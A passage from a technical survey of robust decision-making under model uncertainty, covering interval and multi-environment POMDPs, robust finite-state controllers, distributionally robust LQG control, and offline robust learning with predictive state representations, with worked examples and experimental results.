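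In the sticky version, the same unknown probability appears under several nodes, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. An existing method can be applied to this version. It first ignores the links between these appearances, then divides the range of probabilities into smaller regions until the resulting bound is accurate enough.

A rover example shows how the links can protect a policy. The rover can cross a patch of sand if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and gets stuck otherwise. It measures the size first and then the texture. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should take a longer route. If it has measured the size correctly, nature does the most harm by making it misread the texture as smooth. If it has misread the size as small, nature does the most harm by letting it read the texture correctly, because a second error would cancel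 out the first. A fixed sensor can't do both, so the tolerance for a 10% loss is higher in the sticky version (0.1078) than in the non-sticky one (0.1006).

On three standard problems, the non-sticky search gave these tolerances:

| Acceptable loss | Tiger | RockSample | Baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | 1 | 0.2622 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 1 | 0.4980 |

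In Tiger, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one, and the penalty for a mistake is so large that even a tiny drop in accuracy matters. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling. Even the worst possible sensor reduces its reward by only 35%, so the tolerance is 1 whenever a larger loss is acceptable. In the Baby problem, the agent decides when to feed a baby that may or may not cry when hungry.

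These results were checked by sampling at least 100,000 extreme observation functions for each problem. The worst sticky samples caused the same losses as the worst non-sticky case, so nature's additional freedom made no measurable difference on these problems. For a five-step version of Tiger, both searches found a tolerance of 0.0093, but the non-sticky search took 0.006 seconds and the sticky one took 277 seconds. With six steps, the sticky search ran out of memory. The non-sticky search solved a RockSample problem with 16,385 states and a 47-node controller in about 31 minutes.

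A tolerance can also help an engineer choose between policies that perform equally well when their models are correct. Kraske and colleagues compare two policies for inspecting manufactured parts, one designed for a machine that is right 99% of the time and the other for a machine that is right about 90% of the time. Each accepts about 1 in 100 faulty parts when used with its own machine, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error because it has to combine several readings to reach that rate. For example, a rule that requires two independent passing readings accepts about 1% of faulty parts if each reading is wrong 9.8% of the time. If the error rate of each reading rises by 5 percentage points, this rule accepts about 2.2% of faulty parts, while a rule based on one reading from the better machine accepts 6%.

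## Finite sets of candidate models

Intervals suit an engineer who trusts the structure of a model but not its exact numbers. Sometimes the choice is instead between a few complete models, for example because experts disagree. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* illustrates this with an endangered bird species whose population is low, medium or high. Surveys report only "low" or "high", and a manager repeatedly decides whether to control the feral cats that hunt the birds. According to one expert, controlling the cats leaves a low population low with probability 0.6 and raises a medium one to high with probability 0.4. A second expert puts these probabilities at 0.2 and 0.15. A third agrees with the first about the cats but disagrees about how often surveys report a medium population as high.

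A multi-environment POMDP is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Their transition probabilities, observation probabilities, rewards and initial beliefs may all differ. If Vᵢ(π) is the expected reward of policy π in model i, the problem is

max over π of minᵢ Vᵢ(π).

### What sets a finite list apart

One model on the list is true throughout, so the uncertainty is static. The set is also not rectangular, because each expert's probabilities must be used together. A rectangular set would let nature combine the first expert's 0.6 for a low population with the second expert's 0.15 for a medium one, producing a model more pessimistic about the cats than either expert's.

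Making the set convex would also change the problem. The earlier alarm is right 90% of the time, or wrong 90% of the time if its wires are crossed. A convex set would also include the average of these two models, an alarm that sounds half the time whatever the machine's condition, so its readings are worthless. With either real wiring, the engineer can learn how to read the alarm.

Suppose she can pay 1 to test the alarm on a machine that is certainly sound. She tests it once and inspects the doubtful machine once, then runs the doubtful machine if the two readings match and repairs it if they differ. Under either wiring, this plan identifies the machine's condition correctly with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. After paying for both readings, she expects −3.8 if the machine is worn and 6.2 if it is sound. If the two conditions are equally likely, the plan guarantees an expected 1.2 under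 either wiring, whereas without the test she can guarantee only 0.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes what the agent knows as a multi-belief, which contains one belief about the state for each model. An observation that is impossible under a model eliminates that model. In the engineer's example, no reading eliminates either wiring, but the test still helps because it misleads her only 10% of the time. She can work this out without a prior probability for the wiring.

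### A guarantee or a good average

Suppose two engineers disagree about why a machine vibrates, and there is time to replace only one part:

| Repair | Payoff if engineer 1 is right | Payoff if engineer 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the bearing | 8 | 0 |
| Replace the seal | 2 | 4 |

A policy that always replaces the same part can guarantee at most 2, by choosing the seal. Replacing the bearing with probability 0.2 and the seal otherwise earns 3.2 whichever engineer is right. This is the robust value, which no deterministic policy attains.

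A Bayesian agent instead assigns probabilities to the models and maximises its average reward. With a uniform prior, replacing the bearing earns 4 on average and replacing the seal earns 3, so the agent replaces the bearing and earns nothing if engineer 2 is right. The robust policy avoids this outcome, but its average reward is 0.8 lower.

If engineer 1 is right with probability 0.4, both repairs are worth 3.2, which is the robust value, and no other prior gives the Bayesian agent a lower value. But an agent with this prior is indifferent between the repairs, so it has no reason to randomise in the proportions that the robust policy requires.

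Changing the list also affects the two approaches differently. If a third engineer agrees with the second, a uniform prior over the three opinions makes the seal the better choice, with 3.33 against 2.67. The robust policy stays the same because the extra opinion adds no new model. However, one far-fetched model can determine the robust policy even if nobody thinks it likely.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* points out that the worst-case criterion also requires rewards in all models to be on the same scale. If engineer 2 reported all payoffs at a tenth of their size, the robust policy would always replace the seal, and engineer 1's model would have no influence on it.

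### Letting an adversary choose the initial belief

One can add the unknown model to the hidden state, as a Bayesian agent would, except that nature chooses the prior. Each state becomes a pair (s,i), where the model number i never changes. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* calls the result an adversarial-belief POMDP. Everything about it is known except the initial belief, which nature picks from a set.

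The models may have different initial beliefs about s, so the construction adds a first step in which the agent has no choice. Nature picks i, and s is then drawn from model i's initial belief. Dividing all rewards by γ offsets the extra step of discounting.

The problem is more tractable than its lack of rectangularity suggests because nature moves only once, and the agent then faces an ordinary POMDP. The value function of this POMDP is convex in the belief, and the robust value is its minimum over the beliefs that nature may choose.

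The paper also shows that the kind of disagreement between the models matters less than it seems, because all the variation can be moved into the transitions. Every model starts in the same artificial state, and the first transition leads to a different pair (s,i) in each model. The new problem is only moderately larger.

Moving the variation into the observations requires a larger state space. The new state is a list (s₁, …, sₙ) of the current states of all n models, which run in parallel, and the model number determines which entry produces the observations and rewards. Five models with ten states each need 100,000 combined states. The rewards must still be able to differ between models. If there is only one possible observation and one reward function, the agent faces an ordinary POMDP, for which some deterministic policy is optimal, so the problem cannot represent the choice between the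 bearing and the seal.

### From alpha-vectors to a randomised policy

For a finite horizon, the exact algorithm first computes the alpha-vectors of the enlarged POMDP in the usual way. They don't depend on the initial belief, so nature's choice can wait. If Γ is the set of vectors and Q the set of possible initial states, nature solves a linear program:

- minimise v
- subject to Σₛ α(s) b(s) ≤ v for every α in Γ,
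- and b is a probability distribution over Q.

The dual program finds weights y(α) for the agent:

- maximise v
- subject to Σ over α of y(α) α(s) ≥ v for every s in Q,
- and y is a probability distribution over Γ.

In the repair example, the vectors are (8,0) and (2,4). The first program gives b = (0.4, 0.6), the second gives the vectors weights of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and both give v = 3.2. The agent draws one vector at the start with these probabilities and follows that vector's plan to the end. An equivalent policy randomises at each step, with probabilities that depend on the history.

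For discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, the paper adapts heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the value function. The new version, AB-HSVI, uses the first linear program to find the belief b* at which L is lowest, searches once from there rather than from a known initial belief, updates both bounds and repeats. It stops when the gap between the bounds at the current b* is below a tolerance ε.

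This is enough to bound the error for all initial beliefs. The agent can guarantee L(b*), because L is never below L(b*). Nature can limit the agent to the true value at b*, which is at most U(b*). The robust value therefore lies between L(b*) and U(b*).

### How the cost grows with the number of models

The experiments include a version of RockSample in which the rover knows that exactly one rock is good but not which one. Sampling the good rock earns 10 and sampling a bad one costs 10. The rover can check a rock from a distance, but less reliably the farther away it is. Each model names a different rock as the good one. On a 3 × 3 grid with randomly placed rocks and a discount factor of 0.95, AB-HSVI gave these results:

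| Models | Seconds for the robust policy | Seconds to solve every model separately | Robust value | Lowest value if the model were known | Worst value after planning for the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 20 | 15.55 | 16.31 | −1.35 |
| 3 | 775 | 44 | 14.17 | 15.88 | −0.88 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 44 | 14.37 | 17.17 | −1.35 |

Robustness reduces the reward only slightly here, since the rover can check the rocks before it commits. Planning for the wrong rock loses almost all the reward. But computing time rises steeply with the number of models, and with five models the algorithm did not finish within an hour.

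The layout also affects the running time. A 4 × 4 grid took 131 seconds with two rocks next to the starting point and 1,589 seconds with them in distant corners.

In random versions of the bird problem, AB-HSVI finished within an hour on five of seven instances when the experts disagreed only about observations, on two when they disagreed only about transitions, and on one when they disagreed about both. The authors selected these instances for their difficulty. AB-HSVI took less than 30 seconds on 65 of 100 random instances with three states, three actions and three experts who disagreed only about transitions.

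### A few plans are enough

Brice and colleagues show that, for a finite-horizon POMDP with a finite list of candidate models, deciding whether the robust value reaches a threshold is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single model.

Their proof represents each deterministic plan by a list of n payoffs, one for each model. Randomising over plans produces weighted averages of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 plans are enough to produce any such average. The average with the best worst-case payoff lies on the boundary of the set of these averages, where n plans are enough. With two models, the agent therefore never needs to randomise over more than two plans.

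A full plan can be exponentially large, but its payoffs take up little memory. The theoretical algorithm therefore guesses a plan one branch at a time and deletes each branch after recording its payoffs, but it is far too slow to use.

A second algorithm is faster but may need exponential memory. It starts from the given initial states and builds the possible payoff lists for longer and longer plans, discarding any list that another matches or beats in every model. On a robot navigation problem with two models and two steps, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for the tool from *Multi-Environment POMDPs*. It also took 784 seconds to solve a five-step RockSample problem with 574 states and 35 models, which the older tool could not solve within an hour.

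These comparisons favour the newer method because the older tool was built for discounted problems without a final step. Brice and colleagues identify the horizon as their main obstacle, and none of the problems they solved had more than seven steps.

### Searching a family of a hundred thousand models

A finite set can contain far more models than a panel of experts would propose. If a plant has 12 valves and each may be one of two types, there are 4,096 possible models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* handles such large sets by improving a finite-state controller rather than seeking an optimal policy. Its hidden-model POMDPs are multi-environment POMDPs in which only the transitions and rewards vary. The algorithm, RFPG, alternates between finding the worst model for the current controller and adjusting the controller to do better in that model.

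Checking every model to find the worst one would take too long, so RFPG first groups the models that give the same transition probabilities and reward for each state and action. The resulting description is called a quotient POMDP. An action that operates one valve has only two variants, although there are 4,096 models.

With the controller fixed, nature's choice of variants resembles an ordinary MDP. Solving this MDP as if nature could choose separately in every state gives a lower bound on the controller's reward in every model. If nature's choices all fit one model, that model is the worst. Otherwise the choices contradict each other, for instance by treating the same valve as old in one state and new in another. One can then split the family by the valve's type and compute a bound for each half. If a half's bound is above the reward already found for some model, the worst model can't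 be in that half. RFPG uses PAYNT for this search, a formal verification tool that uses the models' shared structure and returns the exact worst case.

The second step changes the controller's action and memory probabilities. The controller's robust performance is J(π) = minᵢ Jᵢ(π), which may not have a gradient where two models tie for the lowest performance. RFPG therefore uses the gradient of Jᵢ for one of the worst models, a method known as subgradient ascent.

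In the repair example, if y is the probability of replacing the bearing, the payoffs in engineer 1's and engineer 2's models are 2 + 6y and 4 − 4y. At y = 0.5, engineer 2's model gives the lower payoff and its gradient is −4, so y should fall. At y = 0.1, engineer 1's model gives the lower payoff and its gradient is 6, so y should rise. Small enough steps bring y close to 0.2 and avoid the endless alternation that can occur in pessimistic iterative planning.

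With larger controllers the search may end at a local optimum, and a step that improves the controller's performance in one model can worsen it in another. RFPG therefore returns the best controller found before time runs out. In the experiments it took ten gradient steps between searches for the worst model. It chose the number of memory nodes by briefly solving a small sample of the models.

### Testing on models left out of training

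The experiments covered six families of problems. In the obstacle problems, the agent crosses a grid without knowing where the obstacles are. Avoid is a grid world with patrols. In Network, the agent schedules data packets. In Rover, it schedules a Mars rover's tasks on a limited battery, and in Power, it switches an electronic component between power modes.

The baselines were two standard POMDP solvers. Each solver either solved the models separately, keeping the policy with the best worst-case performance, or solved a single POMDP with a uniform prior over the models. Neither approach could handle whole families, so the baselines used random subsets of ten models. RFPG ran once on the same ten models and once on the full family. Each method had a time limit of one hour.

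The table compares worst-case performance over the full family, averaged over ten subsets. Higher scores are better, and RFPG trained on the full family scores 1. Each of the two baseline columns gives the result from the better of the two solvers.

| Family | Models | Solved separately, ten models | Uniform prior, ten models | RFPG, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 81 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
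| Network | 140 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five obstacles | about 12,000 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power | about 131,000 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Training on the full family improves results in the three largest families, where the baselines reach at most 81% of RFPG's result. In the smaller families, a uniform prior over ten models does about as well. The figures for Avoid are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.4.

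The last two columns show how well each approach generalises, since both methods saw the same ten models. The paper describes RFPG's generalisation as much better everywhere except in Network, but only Power shows a large and clear advantage. The differences for Rover and the obstacle problems are 0.05 or less.

One subset of the five-obstacle family shows the difference between the two goals. The policy trained with a uniform prior did better than RFPG's in eight of the ten models, and its average reward was −119 compared with −133. But its worst result was −173, while RFPG's was −149. Over the full family, the worst result was −230 for the uniform-prior policy and −220 for RFPG's. Training RFPG on every model raised its worst result to −206.

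In another test, RFPG trained on a random model in each round instead of the worst one. This made little difference in Network, but in Power the results were much worse and fluctuated widely. A model drawn at random from 131,000 is rarely one on which the controller performs badly.

Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) acknowledges that all these tests used simulated problems with discrete states. The article mentions a possible extension to distributions over the unknown quantities, which would bring the method closer to distributional robustness.

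Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) introduce Lexpop, a method aimed at larger state spaces, in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Lexpop trains a recurrent neural network by simulation, extracts a finite-state controller from it and uses PAYNT to find the model on which that controller performs worst. It then adds this model to a collection and continues training the network on all the models collected so far. They report that Lexpop outperforms existing solvers on problems with large state spaces.

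### Exactness against scale

The exact algorithms find the best policy over a few steps. For discounted rewards, AB-HSVI finds a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best, but in the published tests it scaled poorly beyond a handful of models. RFPG handles more than 100,000 models and computes its controller's worst-case performance exactly, but it doesn't bound how much better another policy might do.

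An exact solver could help answer that question, although none of these papers tries it. No policy can guarantee more over a whole family of models than the optimal robust value for any subset of it. If the state space is small enough, one could therefore run AB-HSVI on three or four of the worst models that RFPG found, and its upper bound would also hold for the full family. If the value guaranteed by RFPG's controller came close to that bound, further search could improve it only slightly.

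## Linear systems with noisy measurements

All the models so far have finitely many states, and exact robust planning for them quickly becomes impractical. Another kind of partially observed problem remains tractable when the noise distributions are uncertain. Its state is a vector of real numbers, such as temperatures or speeds, and it changes linearly:

- xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ
- yₜ = Cxₜ + vₜ

Here u is the agent's control, w a random disturbance, y the measurement and v the sensor noise. The agent knows the matrices A, B and C, and minimises the expected total or long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight state deviations and control effort.

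Suppose an engineer wants to keep a machine at its target temperature. The deviation from the target follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, where uₜ is the engineer's adjustment and wₜ is a disturbance. The thermometer shows yₜ = xₜ + vₜ, where vₜ is measurement noise, and the cost at each step is xₜ² + 2uₜ². Under the nominal model, wₜ and vₜ each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### When the noise is known and Gaussian

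If all noise terms are independent with mean zero, the best control is u = Kx̂, where x̂ is the mean of the state given all measurements so far. The matrix K comes from a recursion called the Riccati equation, which does not involve the noise. In the example K is −0.5, so the engineer always removes half of the estimated deviation.

The noise distribution affects the best policy only through the state estimate x̂. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* that when the state is visible, the best policy does not depend on the noise distribution, so it is already robust. For a hidden state, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* that computing x̂ can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, even when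 the noise is uniform over a polytope.

Gaussian noise avoids this difficulty because the belief is then Gaussian too, and a mean and a covariance matrix describe it completely. The Kalman filter updates both. In the example it predicts the temperature, then moves the prediction towards the new measurement by a fraction g of the difference. If q and r are the variances of w and v, and p is the variance of the prediction error, then in the long run

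g = p / (p + r) and p² = q(p + r).

With q = r = 1, the gain g is 0.62. The average cost per step is 2q + gr = 2.62, where gr is the variance of the estimation error. This combination of filter and linear feedback is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

### A ball around the nominal noise

The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Its square is

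W(P,P̂)² = min E ‖w − ŵ‖²,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing a random w from P with a random ŵ from P̂. A Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution within distance θ of the nominal one. For two Gaussian distributions on a line, both with mean zero, the distance is the difference between their standard deviations. A ball of radius 0.5 around the nominal disturbance therefore includes Gaussian disturbances with standard deviations from 0.5 to 1.5, along with many distributions that are not Gaussian.

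The Gelbrich bound makes these balls easier to work with. It bounds the distance W between two distributions from below using only their means and covariance matrices, and it is exact when both distributions are Gaussian. In one dimension, the bound is W² ≥ (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)².

### Linear policies and Gaussian worst cases

The 2023 paper by Taşkesen and colleagues studies a finite-horizon problem in which nature picks one distribution for the initial state and one for each disturbance and sensor error, each from its own ball around a Gaussian nominal distribution. All noise terms are independent with mean zero. The paper proves that a policy linear in the measurements is optimal and that nature has a worst-case choice in which every distribution is Gaussian.

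The proof first removes the effect of the agent's own controls from the measurements. The agent simulates the system without noise under the same controls and subtracts the simulated measurements from the real ones. What remains depends only on the noise. The proof then encloses the robust value between two simpler problems:

- For an upper bound on the cost, the agent may use only linear policies, while nature may use any distribution whose covariance satisfies the Gelbrich limit.
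- For a lower bound, nature may use only Gaussian distributions, against which a linear policy is the best reply.

Both problems involve only covariance matrices, because the expected quadratic cost of a linear policy depends only on covariances when the means are zero. A minimax theorem shows that the two bounds are equal.

Nature therefore only has to choose a set of covariance matrices, and the agent's best policy is the ordinary LQG controller for them. The paper finds these matrices with the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly solves an LQG problem, calculates how its cost changes with each covariance, and moves the covariances towards the most harmful ones in the balls. With ten state variables and radii of 0.1, this was faster than a general-purpose solver at every horizon tested. A 2026 paper, *A Recursive Domain- and Objective-Adaptive Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, uses a data-driven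 version of the problem as a numerical example.

The 2025 paper by Taşkesen and colleagues extends the theorem to the long-run average cost and to several other measures of distance, and also lets nature shift the mean of the noise. Nature gains nothing from the shift because it commits to its distributions in advance, so the agent can anticipate the shift and cancel it. The worst-case covariance is at least as large as the nominal one in every direction.

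### How the ball changes the filter

In the temperature example, nature's best choice is therefore the largest standard deviation in each ball:

| Radius for disturbance | Radius for sensor noise | Assumed standard deviations | Filter gain | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.62 | 2.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.48 | 3.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.62 | 5.89 |

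A larger ball around the disturbance raises its assumed variance from 1 to 2.25, so the filter gives more weight to each new measurement. A larger ball around the sensor noise makes the filter give less weight to each measurement. If both balls grow equally, the gain and the whole policy stay the same, although the guaranteed cost more than doubles.

Robustness makes little practical difference here. If the disturbance's true standard deviation is 1.5, the robust gain of 0.75 gives a cost of 5.25 per step, compared with 5.33 for the nominal gain of 0.62. If the nominal model is correct, the robust gain gives a cost of 2.67, compared with 2.62 for the nominal gain. Most of the cost comes from the disturbance itself, which no filter can prevent. In larger tests, Taşkesen and colleagues report a significant reduction in worst-case cost and almost no loss under the nominal noise.

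### A nature that reacts to the measurements

Hakobyan and Yang (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Partially Observable Linear Stochastic Systems*, study a stronger opponent. At every step, nature chooses a new disturbance distribution based on all the measurements and controls so far, so the uncertainty is dynamic. For example, nature can raise the temperature when the machine already seems too hot. The sensor noise is Gaussian with a known covariance.

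The exact problem is hard because each step of the Bellman equation requires a search over all distributions in the ball, and because the value depends on the whole history of measurements and controls. Hakobyan and Yang therefore replace the ball with a penalty. Nature may choose any distribution, and the penalty is λ times the squared Wasserstein distance between that distribution and the nominal one. The penalized problem is still intractable when the state is hidden, so they also replace the distance with the Gelbrich bound, which leaves nature to choose only a mean and a covariance.

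The solution has a modified Riccati equation:

Pₜ = Q + Aᵀ(I + Pₜ₊₁Φ)⁻¹Pₜ₊₁A, with Φ = BR⁻¹Bᵀ − I/λ.

As λ grows, the term I/λ goes to zero and the equation approaches the ordinary one. When λ is small, nature incurs only a small penalty for disturbing the system, so the agent has to correct deviations more strongly. The method requires λ to be larger than every eigenvalue of P, because otherwise nature could gain without limit by making the disturbance larger. In the temperature example, λ must be above 3.

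The worst mean is a linear function of the estimated state. The worst covariance comes from a semidefinite program, which resembles a linear program but has matrix variables that may not have negative eigenvalues. In the example it reduces to choosing the standard deviation σ that maximises

X(σ) − (λ − P)σ² + 2λσ,

where X(σ) is the variance of the estimation error. None of this depends on the actual measurements, so the agent can do the expensive calculations in advance. While running, it needs only a Kalman filter that assumes the worst-case disturbance.

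### The guarantee and its limits

The penalty also yields a guarantee for the original ball. No distribution in a ball of radius θ incurs a penalty above λθ², so the average cost is at most

λθ² + ρ(λ),

where ρ(λ) is the value of the penalised problem. Hakobyan and Yang choose the λ that makes this bound smallest. For the temperature example with θ = 0.5, it is about 7.7:

| Assumption about the disturbance | Share of estimated deviation removed | Filter gain | Cost bound |
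|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.50 | 0.62 | 2.62 |
| Nature commits in advance | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| Nature reacts to measurements | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.77 |

Nature changes only the filter if it commits in advance, but it also changes the feedback if it reacts to the measurements, because it then uses part of its budget to push the temperature in the direction of the current deviation. A nature that can react could also ignore the measurements, so no policy can guarantee a cost below 5.25 against it. The bound of 5.77 is therefore at most 10% above the best possible guarantee.

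The guarantee depends on how the agent estimates the state. The derivation uses the mean of the state under whatever distributions nature has chosen, but the agent's filter assumes the worst-case distributions. As with Osogami's robust belief update, the estimate is exact only if nature has chosen the worst-case distributions.

Hakobyan and Yang also calculate how large the ball must be to contain the true distribution with a given probability when the nominal distribution is estimated from N recorded disturbances. If the disturbances are bounded and have n > 4 components, the required radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n). With 20 components, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data.

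### Tests on a power grid

The main experiment uses a model of the New England power grid. The 20 state variables are the rotor angles and frequencies of ten generators, and the agent measures only six of the generators. A shorter paper, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Partially Observable Linear Systems* (2022), tests a finite-horizon version on an unstable system with two state variables and one measurement. In both papers, the agent estimates the nominal disturbance from only five samples. The table gives the mean total cost over 1,000 simulations, with the standard deviation in brackets:

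| System | True disturbance | Robust controller | LQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Gaussian | 4.60 (0.56) | 5.37 (1.40) |
| Two states | Uniform | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.78 (0.27) |
| Power grid | Gaussian | 1,843 (342) | 2,735 (661) |
| Power grid | Uniform | 1,891 (395) | 2,653 (767) |

The robust controller reduced the mean cost by 14% to 33% and made the cost less variable. On the grid, both controllers took about the same time to run once the advance calculations were done. The robust controller remained better however many generators the agent could measure.

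However, LQG is at a severe disadvantage in the grid tests because five samples cannot determine the covariance of 20 variables. The estimate assigns zero variance to at least 15 directions. The ball in the Gaussian grid test had a radius of only 0.001, while each component of the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.1. The large improvement from such a small ball is probably due more to the fragility of the estimate than to the size of the threat. LQG with a somewhat enlarged covariance matrix would be a fairer baseline. Taşkesen and colleagues recommend this as a simple safeguard, but neither paper by Hakobyan and Yang compares against it.

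The radius also has to be tuned. The cost on new data fell slightly as the radius grew to 0.001, then rose as larger radii made the controller too cautious.

### Relative entropy at each step

Relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is another measure of distance from the nominal noise. It is the average of ln(f̃/f) under the actual density f̃, where f is the nominal density. If both densities are one-dimensional Gaussians with mean zero, and s is the ratio of the actual variance to the nominal variance, it equals ½(s − 1 − ln s). A limit of 0.22 therefore allows the same variance, 2.25, as the Wasserstein radius of 0.5 does.

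Relative entropy and Wasserstein distance differ most when the nominal variance is zero in some direction, as in the grid tests. A relative entropy ball then keeps the error in the nominal estimate because it excludes every disturbance in that direction, however small, while a Wasserstein ball still allows small ones.

Earlier work limited the total relative entropy over the horizon. Falconi, Ferrante and Zorzi (2023), in *Distributionally Robust LQG Control under Distributed Uncertainty*, object that this allows all the uncertainty to be concentrated at one moment, so an aircraft controller, for example, would have to prepare for an unrealistically strong gust. They set a separate limit for each step, which can be tighter when the wind forecast is more reliable. The optimal control is still linear and the worst-case noise is still Gaussian, but the mean and variance of the noise both differ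 from their nominal values.

Despite the title, the agent in that paper sees the full state. In *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to noisy measurements, with separate limits on the disturbance and the sensor noise. They prove that a linear policy remains optimal, and compute it by alternating between the agent's best reply and nature's, which provably converges.

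### Why finite POMDPs are harder

These methods assume that A, B and C are correct. If the true A in the temperature example were 1.1 instead of 1, the model would be wrong by 0.1x at each step. This error grows with the deviation, so no fixed ball around the disturbance covers it. Falconi and colleagues can account for it when the state is visible, because their limit is allowed to grow with the square of the state. For hidden states, Fochesato and colleagues offer only an approximate method when the limit depends on the agent's decisions. In a finite POMDP, the uncertain quantities are the transition and observation probabilities, which correspond to these matrices.

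The quadratic cost is just as important because it lets the agent and nature ignore everything about a distribution except its mean and covariance. In a finite POMDP, by contrast, the value is a maximum over alpha-vectors and depends on the whole belief. Some infinite-horizon problems are undecidable even when every probability is known. Linear systems also become harder if the controls or states have limits, such as a maximum heating power. Researchers then usually search only among linear policies, without proof that one of them is optimal.

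Finally, when the noise in the state and the measurement is additive, the agent has no reason to seek information. The Kalman filter's error variance is the same whatever the engineer does to the temperature, which is why she can design the filter and the feedback separately. In the earlier maintenance example, she learns something from the alarm only if she pays for an inspection, so she has to weigh the value of the information against its cost.

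## Learning a robust policy from data

The planning methods above take the nominal model and the uncertainty set as given. An engineer who has only records of earlier runs must first estimate the nominal model.

When the state is visible, she can put a confidence interval around every transition frequency in the records. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes a standard way to combine the intervals, which divides the permitted probability of error equally among all transitions. A machine with two states and three actions has 12 transition probabilities, so for 95% overall confidence, each interval can fail with a probability of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. Robust planning over these intervals gives a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for models whose states consist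 of several variables.

### Why hidden states are harder to learn about

If the state is hidden, the records contain only actions and observations, so there are no state transitions to count. Suppose records of single inspections show an alarm half the time. If half the machines are worn, these records fit the nominal alarm, with its probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. They also fit a useless alarm that sounds half the time whatever the machine's condition.

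Inspecting the same machine twice helps distinguish the nominal alarm from the useless one, because two alarms in a row have a probability of 0.34 with the nominal alarm and 0.25 with the useless one. But pairs of readings from the nominal alarm also fit a model in which 70% of machines are worn and the alarm probability is about 0.70 for worn machines and 0.04 for the others. Ruling out this model requires a third reading per machine. Even then, the readings don't determine which of the two conditions is the worn one.

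The number of possible histories is another obstacle. With three possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 6²⁰, or nearly four quadrillion, histories of 20 steps, so few long histories will appear in the records twice. Sometimes this difficulty is unavoidable. For example, if a machine works only after the right sequence of 20 two-way settings and gives no sign of progress before the end, about one random sequence in a million succeeds.

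*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) explains that learning a POMDP can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. It also cites a 2022 result by Liu and colleagues, who showed that a polynomial number is enough if the agent can distinguish the hidden states using a few consecutive observations and actions.

### Predictive state representations

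A predictive state representation (PSR) replaces the hidden state with the probabilities of future observations, which the engineer can check against her records. In the maintenance example, let p be the probability that the next inspection gives an alarm. With the nominal alarm, the probability that the next two inspections both give alarms is always p − 0.16, whatever happened before. After an alarm, the new value of p is therefore

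(p − 0.16) / p.

p rises from 0.5 to 0.68 after one alarm and to 0.76 after two. These values correspond to beliefs of 0.8 and 0.94 that the machine is worn, but wear does not appear in the update.

In general, one can write a matrix with a row for each history up to a given step and a column for each possible future. Each entry is the probability of the observations in both, given the actions in both. If the matrix has rank k, every column is a linear combination of some k of them. The futures in those k columns are called core tests, and a PSR uses their probabilities given the history in place of the belief. For a POMDP, the rank is at most the number of hidden states. With ten past inspections and ten future ones, the machine's matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, but its rank is 2.

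Huang, Liang and Yang (2023) note in *Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations* that PSRs include MDPs and a rich class of POMDPs.

### Two kinds of uncertainty set

In *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2024) use predictive state representations (PSRs) to learn a robust policy from a fixed dataset. They believe this is the first study of robust learning with unknown probabilities when the latest observation does not reveal the state.

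The records contain N runs of H steps each, all from the nominal system. The agent doesn't know this system, but it knows how much the true system may differ from it. The total reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on actions and observations. In the maintenance example, the observations would therefore have to include breakdowns.

The paper measures distance by relative entropy or by total variation, which is half the L1 distance. It considers two kinds of set:

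- A T-type set limits how far the distribution of the next observation may be from the nominal one after each history.
- A P-type set limits the distance between the distributions of the whole observation sequence, for each sequence of actions.

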